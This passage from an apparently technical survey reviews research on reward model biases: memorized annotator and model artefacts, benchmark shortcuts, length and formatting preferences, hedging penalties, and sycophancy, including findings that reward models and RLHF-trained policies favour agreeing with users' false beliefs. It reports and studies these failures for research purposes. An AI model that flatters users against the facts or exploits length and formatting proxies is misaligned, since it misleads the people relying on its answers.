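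Another artefact arises when different models write the candidate answers. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 copies of a small reward model on overlapping parts of PRISM, and did the same for Community Alignment. Each preference pair was in the training data of 20 copies and absent from that of the other 5. They measured memorization of a pair as the average probability that the 20 copies trained on it gave to the annotator's choice, minus the average from the other 5. If those averages are 0.9 and 0.4, the pair's memorization is 0.5.

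The researchers then predicted these values from 84 automatically annotated features of each response and from information about the dataset. The strongest predictor was how much more highly the user had rated the chosen response than the rejected one. In PRISM, the next strongest was which language model had written each response. The reward models were not given the language models' names, but a response's style gives clues to which one wrote it. When a generally unpopular language model had written the chosen response, copies of the reward model that had not trained on the pair did much worse than usual, while copies that had trained on it did only moderately worse. The reward models appear to have learned which language models people usually prefer and memorized the exceptions.

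Knowing which model wrote a response is useful evidence of its quality within PRISM, because the reward models' ranking of the 21 models that wrote responses correlates with people's ranking. Relying on that evidence becomes a shortcut when a weak model writes a good answer, or when the responses come from a model outside the dataset.

In Community Alignment, one model wrote all the candidate answers, but there was also an artefact, this time related to the annotators. The reward models did poorly on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. These annotators had similar English proficiency to the others and discussed similar topics. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that the reward models memorized traits of this group, although their analysis shows only associations. The main experiments used a model with 1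 billion parameters, and a smaller set of runs on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

The effects of memorization vary between reward models. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on Cohere's language model Command A, describes reward models whose performance collapsed on a second pass through the same data. But of the 18 best reward models that Malik and colleagues trained on different combinations of data and base model, eight had made two passes.

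Public reward models also overrate some chatbots compared with human voters. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used five reward models to score many chatbots' answers to 805 questions and compared the average scores with ratings from LMArena votes. Scores generally rose with the ratings, but Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO sometimes scored higher than much stronger chatbots. The ratings imply how often it should beat GPT-4o-mini, and the five reward models' errors on that win rate ranged from 0.16 to 0.64, where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is the largest possible error. The overrated chatbots had all gone through preference optimization, so they may have learned the features that reward models favour. However, LMArena voters have biases of their own, so the ratings are not a neutral standard.

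### Surface rules in a benchmark

The pairs used to test reward models can contain similar traces of how they were made. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searched RewardBench 2 for simple rules that predict the correct response without regard to quality. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes rules based on surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. The method then runs every rule on the data, keeps those significantly associated with a label, and retests them on held-out data.

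Rules survived in five of the benchmark's six parts. Length and formatting distinguished the rejected responses in Focus, which tests whether an answer stays on topic. Markdown headers were informative in Factuality, as was a didactic opening in Math. Length mattered even in Ties, where several answers are equally correct. The strongest association was in Safety, where an apologetic refusal multiplied the odds of one label by 161. That rule is hardly spurious, because Malik and colleagues built each safety item from one response that declines the request and three that comply, so the wording of a refusal nearly identifies the correct answer.

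In the sixth part, Precise Instruction Following, none of 95 candidate rules survived. Its prompts include constraints such as avoiding the letter "u", and a program checks whether each response meets them. Since the constraints vary, a surface rule that works for one prompt may be irrelevant to the next. Ravuru and Srivastava caution that surface signals may still exist that their rules can't express. Sample size is probably not the whole explanation, because the search found a rule in Ties, which has only 102 prompts, compared with 160 here.

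All 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list had their lowest score on Precise Instruction Following. That would make sense if surface rules help reward models elsewhere, but checking for a missing letter is also hard for a model that reads text in multi-letter tokens.

Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model uses these rules. Their experiments on other tasks suggest that some would go unused. They found ten rules in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, then edited the patterns out of the text while preserving its meaning. One classifier's predictions changed as expected for nine of the rules, and another's for only six. One rule that neither classifier used had multiplied the odds of a label by ten in the data.

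### What the base model passes on

Where the pairs give little information about a feature, the reward model's starting weights have more influence. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for this influence in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They gave ten public reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. Of two models from the same developer, the one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest and the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. Neither answer is more correct or coherent than the other, so those criteria do not explain the preference, and it belongs to the residual.

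The models also tended to give higher scores to more common words. After the researchers accounted for whether a word was positive or negative, this held for five of the ten models on the "greatest thing" prompt and eight on the prompt asking for the worst thing ever. Language models assign higher probabilities to common words, and Christian and colleagues suspect that some of this tendency carries over to the reward model's scores. Other oddities probably come from the preference data. Some models gave very low scores to words for minority groups, perhaps because such words appear disproportionately in rejected responses.

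This first study found weak evidence for inheritance. The researchers tested how well base model, developer, size and position on the RewardBench leaderboard explained the similarity between models' rankings. In the best-fitting regression, leaderboard position had a coefficient of 0.69 and base model only 0.05.

A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), provided better evidence. It used 54 versions of the question and a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "friends" and "relationships"). Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did. When the question asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The original language models showed the same pattern in the probabilities they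 gave these words, even before instruction tuning.

The formula for the optimal policy provides another way to compare two language models. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

With Gemma as the reference policy π_ref and Llama as π, r is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Christian and colleagues weighted the log ratio by the two models' average probability for each token, so that tokens unlikely under both models count for little. Of about 85,500 shared tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models they tried.

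To separate the base model's effect from that of the data, the researchers trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same pairs with the same settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. Across runs of different sizes, the gap largely disappeared with roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, still differed from both of the others with that many pairs. A gap also remained between another group's Llama and Gemma reward models after more than 630,000 pairs, but that group had used a training method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text.

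These experiments tested single words on two dimensions of value, so they don't show how much an inherited leaning affects the score of a full-length answer. RewardBench 2 uses full-length answers, but it measures skill rather than taste. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 did better at math than ones built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, regardless of the preference data used for training.

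The base model also mattered in an experiment that used 17 reward models to train a policy by reinforcement learning. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reasonably good reward models from the policy's own lineage generally raised the average to around 60 if their training prompts resembled the policy's. Reward models with a different starting point, including some with top scores on the benchmark, often failed to improve the policy.

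## Length, formatting, answer order, confidence and writing style

A reward model's preference for one feature of a response is hard to isolate because features tend to vary together. Longer answers usually contain more information, so a correlation between length and reward doesn't show whether the model rewards the information or the extra words. Researchers therefore use counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of a response that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one attribute. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate such pairs as training data to separate the quality of the content from its wordiness.

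Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used controlled comparisons to test five reward models for several biases. The oldest, which the OpenAssistant project released in 2023, is called DeBERTa after its underlying network. Three come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and were trained with the same procedure on different base models: Skywork-Llama-8B, Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. Malik and colleagues trained the fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B.

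### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three sets of preference pairs: answers to web questions (WebGPT), answers from technical forums (Stack) and synthetic dialogues (RLCD). The labels favored longer answers only mildly, with the longer answer preferred in 56, 60 and 63 percent of pairs respectively. But among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and the models' scores was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67.

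The course of training suggests how a mild lean toward longer answers became a strong one. Even after several passes through the data, the reward models scored the two answers in most pairs almost equally. When they ranked a pair confidently, the preferred answer was usually the longer one if they were right and the shorter one if they were wrong.

Policies trained against these rewards wrote longer answers. To estimate how much of the gain in reward came from something other than length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measured the gain within each bin. Gains within bins accounted for only 2 percent of the total for WebGPT, 27 percent for RLCD and 53 percent for Stack. The WebGPT figure is unreliable because the policy's average answer had grown from 100 to 230 tokens, so few bins contained answers from both before and after training. With a stronger KL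 penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the WebGPT share was 15 percent.

The researchers also trained policies on a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. When language models judged the answers, these policies beat the starting model about as often as policies trained on the learned reward did. The win rates on WebGPT were 56 percent for the length reward and 58 percent for the learned reward, and on RLCD they were 64 and 63 percent. Any bias the judges had toward long answers can't fully explain these results. The length-trained WebGPT policy averaged only 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of just 48 percent.

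Fein and colleagues isolated length with GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems whose solutions can be short or long and equally correct. They had a Llama model attempt each problem 100 times and kept one correct solution, averaging 171 words, and one wrong solution, averaging 184. The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

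| Reward model | Concise correct solution (%) | Verbose correct solution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar, so its 84 percent on verbose solutions comes from a preference for length. The four newer models have the opposite bias and lost between 7.5 and 25 points. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. Some penalty for length is reasonable because padding makes a solution worse, but the penalty shouldn't outweigh correctness. The small model that wrote the longer versions may also have introduced some errors.

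The same four models nevertheless tend to give longer answers higher scores on RewardBench 2, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. The two results are compatible because longer answers in a benchmark often contain more content as well as more words. A correlation pooled over many prompts also includes the prompt offset, so it will be positive if prompts that call for long answers happen to get high scores. Fein and colleagues had the five models score 64 answers to each of 512 general instructions. The absolute correlation between length and reward averaged 0.32 across all the answers pooled together, but 0.10 among answers to the same prompt, which is the figure that matters for best-of-n.

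The effect of length varies in other recent measurements. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model scored five candidates for each of 5,000 prompts and gave the longest one the top score 31 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. Language models used as judges can respond more strongly to length. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), an answer to a medical question that was twice as long as another answer ranked 1.3 places higher on average, after the analysis accounted for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer.

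### When the longer answer is better

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a method for reducing the correlation between reward and length, but questions whether an unbiased reward should have zero correlation, since people often prefer thorough explanations and sometimes explicitly ask for detail.

Requiring a reward to have zero correlation with length can limit how closely it tracks quality. If true quality has a correlation of ρ with length, a reward uncorrelated with length can have a correlation of at most √(1 − ρ²) with quality. This limit is 0.95 when ρ = 0.3 and 0.6 when ρ = 0.8, so the requirement does the most harm on prompts where length and quality are closely linked.

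According to *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025), users tend to want a longer answer when they ask for something to be explained as if to a five-year-old, but a direct one when they ask what makes garlic spicy. The researchers split WebGPT answer pairs by whether annotators had preferred the longer answer. An ordinary reward model chose wrongly in 19 percent of the pairs where they had and in 64 percent of the rest. Two existing corrections lowered the overall correlation between length and reward from 0.51 to about −0.1. The error rate rose to 44 to 45 percent where annotators had preferred the longer answer and fell to 37 to 39 percent elsewhere.

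Part of this trade-off follows from how the researchers divided the data, because any model that relies less on length will do worse where the longer answer won. The drop in overall accuracy, from 62 percent to 58 or 59 percent, is better evidence that the corrections removed something useful.

Bu and colleagues' own model lets the importance of length vary with the prompt:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + g(x) × ℓ(x, y)

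Here q is a quality score trained to be uncorrelated with length, ℓ is a score trained to follow length, and g is a weight the model predicts from the prompt alone. The overall correlation was −0.02, closer to zero than with either existing correction, but accuracy was 63 percent. The correlation can therefore be near zero whether the model handles length well or badly, because it averages over prompts that call for different treatment of length.

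### Formatting

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) extended this work to other surface features in *From Lists to Emojis*. They collected responses that contained a format such as bold text or a list, and removed only that format to create 200 pairs for each format. A model unaffected by the format should prefer the formatted version half the time. The table gives some of the actual percentages, counting ties as half a win.

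| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 |
| OffsetBias-RM | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 |

All four favor bold text, but the three reward models differ on most other formats. ArmoRM, which combines scores for several named qualities, neither favors nor penalizes lists. OffsetBias-RM is FsfairX retrained on data designed to remove several other biases. It favors bold text less than FsfairX does, but favors lists more.

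Very little data is enough to create a formatting preference. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on data without lists, and it preferred lists in 51 percent of test pairs. When they added pairs in which the list version always won, making up 0.7 percent of the data, the figure rose to 77.5 percent. Adding the same share of pairs favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5 to 88 percent. These pairs are unusually effective because the two responses differ only in format, so the Bradley-Terry gradient acts only on that difference.

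Labels based on named criteria seem to reflect format preferences less. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rates each response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the average rating determines which response wins. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format preferences in UltraFeedback than in datasets of overall judgments.

A win rate shows how often a reward model scores one format above another, but not by how much. When two responses are otherwise identical, even a tiny bonus for a format makes it win nearly every time. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, give an example in which FsfairX scored two explanations of why leaves change colour in autumn. A long one that used bold text and invented an "autumn hormone" scored −3.031, and a plain, correct one scored −3.047. Under the Bradley-Terry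 formula, that gap implies a 50.4 percent chance that a person prefers the false explanation, which is nearly a tie, but best-of-n would still have kept the false one because its score was higher.

Shinoda and colleagues study five format-related biases, each measured by a simple count:

- Length: the number of characters.
- Paragraphs: the number of paragraph breaks.
- Overlap: the share of the response's tokens that also appear in the prompt.
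- Exclamation marks: how many there are.
- Bold text: the number of Markdown bold markers.

For each feature, they divided RewardBench pairs by whether the better response had more or less of it. FsfairX was right in 95 percent of pairs when the better response was longer and 78 percent when it was shorter. The figures were 93 and 76 percent for paragraphs and 91 and 71 percent for exclamation marks. Overlap had a small opposite effect, with 79 and 82 percent. A reward model with 70 billion parameters had gaps of only 1 to 7 points on these four features. The results for bold text are less informative. When the better response had less bold text, accuracy was always exactly 66.67 or 100 percent, which suggests there were very few such pairs.

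Part of each gap may reflect difficulty, because these pairs are not counterfactual. A benchmark that pairs a short correct answer with a long, plausible wrong one tests whether the reward model can detect the error as well as whether it prefers longer answers.

### Answer order

The order of options within a prompt can affect a reward model's scores, even though the model scores each response separately and so avoids the order effects that can arise when a language model compares two responses side by side. Fein and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions with the correct option in each position from A to D and measured accuracy for each position. Across four datasets, the standard deviation of accuracy between positions was 15 to 28 points for DeBERTa and 1 to 17 points for the newer models.

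They also listed the options in an ordinary sentence and scored each option as a free-form answer. DeBERTa was 13 to 37 points more accurate, depending on the dataset, when the correct option came last. The newer models generally favoured the first option, by up to 24 points. The 24-point gap was for Skywork-Llama-8B on math questions, and its gap on the other three datasets was at most about 3 points. Models may rely on position when they can't solve the question, which would help explain why the effect is often largest in math.

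A policy cannot rearrange the options in a user's prompt, so it could exploit this bias only by choosing the favoured position too often. Developers also rarely train reward models on multiple-choice questions. The bias may matter more when people use reward models to grade answers to such questions.

### Expressions of doubt

To measure the effect of hedging, Fein and colleagues introduced each answer both directly ("The answer is") and with a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is"). They argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer.

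The five models often broke this order. Hedging the correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points compared with when both answers were direct. The drop ranged from 9 points for DeBERTa to 31 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. On math questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the direct wrong one only 26.5 percent of the time. The models also usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was direct than when it was hedged. AllenAI-Llama-8B was an exception on PlausibleQA, a general-knowledge dataset, where it scored the hedged form higher 63 percent of the time.

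Hedging carries some information about correctness. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), language models' hedged answers were wrong 64 percent of the time and their unhedged answers 40 percent. A reward model that can't check an answer might therefore reasonably score it somewhat lower for hedging. That doesn't justify preferring the unhedged version of a wrong answer, because both versions are equally wrong and the hedged one at least warns the reader.

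On math questions, the penalty also depended little on whether the reward model itself could answer the question. The four newer models preferred the direct form of the correct answer at least 99 percent of the time, whether or not they had ranked the answers correctly. The results on PlausibleQA were more encouraging, since AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the direct form 85 percent of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 24 percent when it had not.

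Annotators are a plausible source of this preference, since those who labelled HH-RLHF also tended to reject responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected.

The researchers also added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which level the reward model scored highest. Ideally, the model would favour high confidence on questions it could answer and low confidence on the rest. The correlation between the favoured level and the model's own correctness ranged from 0.00 for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

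### Resemblance to a particular language model

Reward models may also respond to the writing style of particular language models. To measure a response's resemblance to a language model m, Fein and colleagues take the log-probability that m assigns to the response and divide it by the response's size in bytes, which gives s_m(y | x). Since ordinary, predictable text has a high value under any model, they subtract the median for the other models in the comparison:

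Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(y | x) − median of s(y | x) over the other models

A positive value means the response is more typical of m than of the others. The researchers calculated this for ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 4,800 responses to prompts from real users, and correlated the results with the reward scores.

The correlations averaged only 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute size, but some were much larger. The highest was 0.37, between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's scores and resemblance to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which suggests that this resemblance accounts for about 14 percent of the variance in reward ranks (0.37 squared). All five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. DeBERTa also favoured the style of the older Llama 2 chat models, but the three Skywork models penalized it.

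The reward models did not simply favour their own base models. Skywork-Qwen-8B is built on Qwen3-8B, but its scores correlated more with resemblance to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (0.17) than with resemblance to Qwen3-8B (0.06).

Fein and colleagues interpret these correlations as a bias toward particular styles. But text that is especially likely under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may also be better, which would explain why all five reward models favour it. The analysis uses no counterfactual pairs to separate style from quality and pools responses to different prompts, so the prompt offset may contribute too.

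### Removing a feature from the activations

Fein and colleagues tried to remove several of these biases without retraining the reward models. They first build a difference-of-means probe, a direction in the activation vector h that corresponds to the feature. For length, they collect activations for verbose correct solutions (h⁺) and for concise correct solutions to the same problems (h⁻), and subtract one average from the other:

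p = (mean of h⁺ − mean of h⁻) / ‖mean of h⁺ − mean of h⁻‖

The denominator scales p to a length of 1. Null-space projection then removes the part of each new activation vector that lies along p:

h_null = h − α(p · h)p

With α = 1, the usual setting, nothing is left along p. To correct several biases at once, the researchers make the probes perpendicular to one another and subtract the component along each. For a reward model with the scalar head described earlier, r = h · w, the new score is

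r_null = r − α(p · h)(p · w)

The size of the correction depends on how strongly the response shows the feature, p · h, and on how much the scalar head rewards it, p · w. If the head penalizes verbosity, p · w is negative and the projection raises the scores of verbose responses. The procedure can therefore correct a bias in either direction, but it also removes any useful information that lies along p.

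For length, the projection raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on verbose correct solutions from 56 to 76 percent and left its accuracy on concise ones almost unchanged. DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose solutions fell from 84 to 47 percent, close to chance, because it had relied on length. The projection reduced the average penalty for hedging from 22.6 points to nearly zero. It was less effective for answer order, where Skywork-Llama-8B's 24-point advantage for the first option in math fell only to 19. The corrections lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, which measures general ability, by less than one point.

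On RewardBench 2, removing the length direction increased the correlation between AllenAI-Llama-8B's scores and length from 0.37 to 0.44, because it removed a penalty on verbosity. A developer aiming for zero correlation would count this as a failure.

The researchers also tested the projection in best-of-64 sampling and compared it with *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), a method that estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts it. On general instructions, the calibration lowered the pooled correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04, but the within-prompt correlation stayed at about 0.12 in absolute value. The projection reduced the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04. It improved answer quality less. On math problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, almost entirely because of DeBERTa, while the newer models' accuracy changed by at most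 0.2 points.

Shinoda and colleagues intervene on individual neurons instead. For each of their five features, they find the neurons whose activations most consistently rise or fall with the feature and replace those activations with fixed median values, m*. They then compare two responses by

r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*)

where x₁ and x₂ each stand for the prompt together with one response. Differences in the selected neurons can no longer affect the result. Most of these neurons are in the reward model's early layers, which suggests that it detects format from shallow cues. *SteerRM* (2026) also found formatting features in early layers, and many of the same features worked across different reward models.

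The neuron intervention had little effect on benchmark accuracy. When the better response was shorter, FsfairX's accuracy rose only from 77.9 to 78.0 percent. A simple length penalty raised it to 85.1 percent, but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points when the better response was longer. The intervention may avoid such trade-offs largely because it changes fewer than 0.1 percent of FsfairX's neurons. It had a larger effect on trained policies. When a smaller reward model, GRM, labelled the training data for a Llama policy, the intervention raised the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 37.5 to 41.9 percent. A language model judged those comparisons, so its biases may have affected the result.

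### Simple and complex biases

Fein and colleagues classify length, hedging and answer order as low-complexity biases, which a linear correction can reduce without much damage. They classify agreement with the user and model style as high-complexity biases, which are hard to correct this way. One possible reason is that spurious features correlate with quality and with each other, so suppressing one shifts pressure to another, as Lamparth and colleagues found with length penalties.

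To check the classification, the researchers trained a linear classifier to detect each feature from the activations, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier on what remained. For hedging, the first classifier had an AUC of 0.81 to 1.00 and the second 0.52 to 0.56, close to chance. A single direction therefore contained nearly all the information about hedging that a linear classifier could detect.

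The results for style and answer order look similar, although only style is treated as complex. The AUC for style fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, and the AUC for answer order fell from 0.64–0.94 to 0.51–0.54. Length, supposedly a simple bias, was still detectable in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B after the removal, with an AUC of 0.77. The case for treating style as complex therefore depends less on these results than on the argument that style is entangled with content and varies with the prompt.

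The evidence is clearer for agreement with the user. Here the classifiers had to distinguish agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a correct one, and even the first one's AUC was only 0.49 to 0.77. When Fein and colleagues removed a direction for agreement in general, the reward models usually became less likely to favour users' wrong suggestions, but in most cases also less likely to favour correct ones.

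## Agreement with the user

Padding a correct answer leaves it correct, so researchers can vary length while holding correctness fixed. They can't do this with agreement on a question of fact. A correct answer has to disagree with a user who writes that muscle turns into fat without exercise, and agree with one who writes that it doesn't. Researchers use the term sycophancy for agreement or praise that the facts don't warrant.

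A reward model that can't check a claim can only learn how agreement affects quality on average. Suppose agreeing adds one point of quality when the user is right and subtracts one point when the user is wrong. If users in the training data are right 80 percent of the time, agreement adds 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. A bonus for agreement then makes the reward model more accurate on its training data, but the model also gives that bonus when the user is wrong.

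Fein and colleagues selected questions for which a reward model gave the correct answer the highest score, then added a user's suggested answer, either right or wrong, to the prompt. Ideally, the correct answer would still score highest in both cases.

| Reward model | Sided with a wrong user (%) | Sided with a right user (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
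| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |

AllenAI-Llama-8B almost always agreed with users who were right, but it also agreed with most who were wrong. DeBERTa switched away from the correct answer in 40 percent of cases even when the user had suggested that answer. Any suggestion seems to disrupt its scoring, so deference may not explain all of its agreement with wrong users. The linear correction described earlier tended to reduce agreement with users whether they were right or wrong.

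Researchers can vary agreement without making an answer false when the question is a matter of opinion. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) generated 100 opinionated questions, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. A language model made a response to each question more flattering, then rewrote that version to remove the flattery, so both versions had been rewritten. People preferred the flattering version about half the time, and so did four reward models on average. Three language models used as judges preferred it 75 to 85 percent of the time. The reward models still often disagreed with the human majority about individual pairs, so their similar overall rate doesn't mean they had learned when people like flattery.

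### What annotators reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that annotators favour agreement. GPT-4 compared the responses in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted the annotators' choice in 71.3 percent of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

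Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of a response winning, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped a response win, but the belief feature measures only agreement with the user, whether or not the user is correct. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points with the others held fixed.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. A language model gave each claim a label such as valid, invalid or contested, and placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a check on 299 examples, its judgments matched the human majority 92 percent of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the chosen response was the more agreeable one minus how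 often it was the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | LMArena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreeing is appropriate, which weakens the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter. In LMArena, however, the largest reported gap is for invalid moral and interpersonal claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train reward models on the data, and their gaps are not adjusted for other qualities of the responses, as the regression by Sharma and colleagues is. They also point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, agreement can be preferred for good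 reasons and a model can still learn to associate it with reward in general.

### Truthful and sycophantic answers compared

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They then used the reward model to compare a sycophantic answer with a bare correction and with a correction that explained why the user was wrong. To make the sycophantic answers persuasive, they sampled 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a related reward model scored highest.

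The Claude 2 reward model scored the sycophantic answer higher than the bare correction 95 percent of the time. This may largely reflect a preference for explanation over flat contradiction, since the model usually scored the explained correction higher than the sycophantic answer. On the hardest misconceptions, however, it still scored the sycophantic answer higher than the explained correction 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, so collecting more labels of the same kind might not solve the problem.

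The reward model could detect more falsehoods than its ordinary scores suggest. When the researchers put a request for truthful answers before the conversation, best-of-n sampling with the same model selected less sycophantic responses. They also sampled 4,096 responses per misconception from a policy instructed to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, the response with the highest ordinary score was sycophantic about 75 percent of the time. An ideal judge that always prefers the truth still selected a sycophantic response about 25 percent of the time, because sometimes none of the samples was truthful.

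Optimization had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n selection from an ordinary policy made answers less likely to follow a user's wrong guess or to repeat a user's misattribution of a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat such misattributions and to give feedback that varied with whether the user liked the text.

### When optimization increases agreement

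Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition under which optimization makes a policy agree more. Consider a prompt that expresses a false belief, and let p be the probability that the reference policy agrees with it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing responses and m₀ the average over the correcting ones. By the formula for the optimal policy, the probability of agreement changes by

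p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

Agreement therefore rises exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. The change is small if the reference policy almost always agrees or almost never does, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero.

When optimization is weak (β is large), exp(r/β) is approximately 1 + r/β, and the condition depends only on the mean reward gap:

Δ = (mean reward of agreeing responses) − (mean reward of correcting responses)

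A positive gap means that a little optimization increases agreement. Stronger optimization gives more weight to the highest scores, which can reduce agreement instead. In an invented example, a policy agrees with the user half the time, and every agreeing response scores 1. Of the correcting responses, 90 percent score 0 and 10 percent score 5, for a mean of 0.5, so the gap is +0.5. Under weak optimization (β = 5), agreement rises from 50 to 51 percent. Under stronger optimization (β = 1), it falls to 15 percent, because training favours the few corrections that score 5.

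For best-of-n, the corresponding weight is Uⁿ⁻¹, where U is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than the given one. Agreement increases if agreeing responses have a higher average weight than the others. In the same example, best-of-4 returns an agreeing response 77 percent of the time, but best-of-64 only 4 percent, because 64 samples nearly always include an excellent correction. If the two groups' scores were exchanged, the gap would be negative and strong optimization would increase agreement.

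The gap depends on how annotators judge pairs with one agreeing and one correcting response. If their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model learns them perfectly, Δ equals the average log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing response. That average can be negative even if annotators usually prefer agreement. For example, if they prefer the agreeing response 60 percent of the time in nine-tenths of pairs and 1 percent of the time in the rest, they prefer it 54 percent of the time overall. The average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.1, so the reward model would give correcting responses higher scores on average.

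Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the misconception. LMArena's large gap for invalid moral claims fits this conjecture, since its voters judge answers to their own prompts. But Community Alignment's participants also started the conversations they judged, and they showed almost no preference for agreement. The comparison doesn't settle the question, because Community Alignment's four candidate answers all came from one model and the two answers in a pair were equally agreeable 70 percent of the time.

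### Measuring the reward gap

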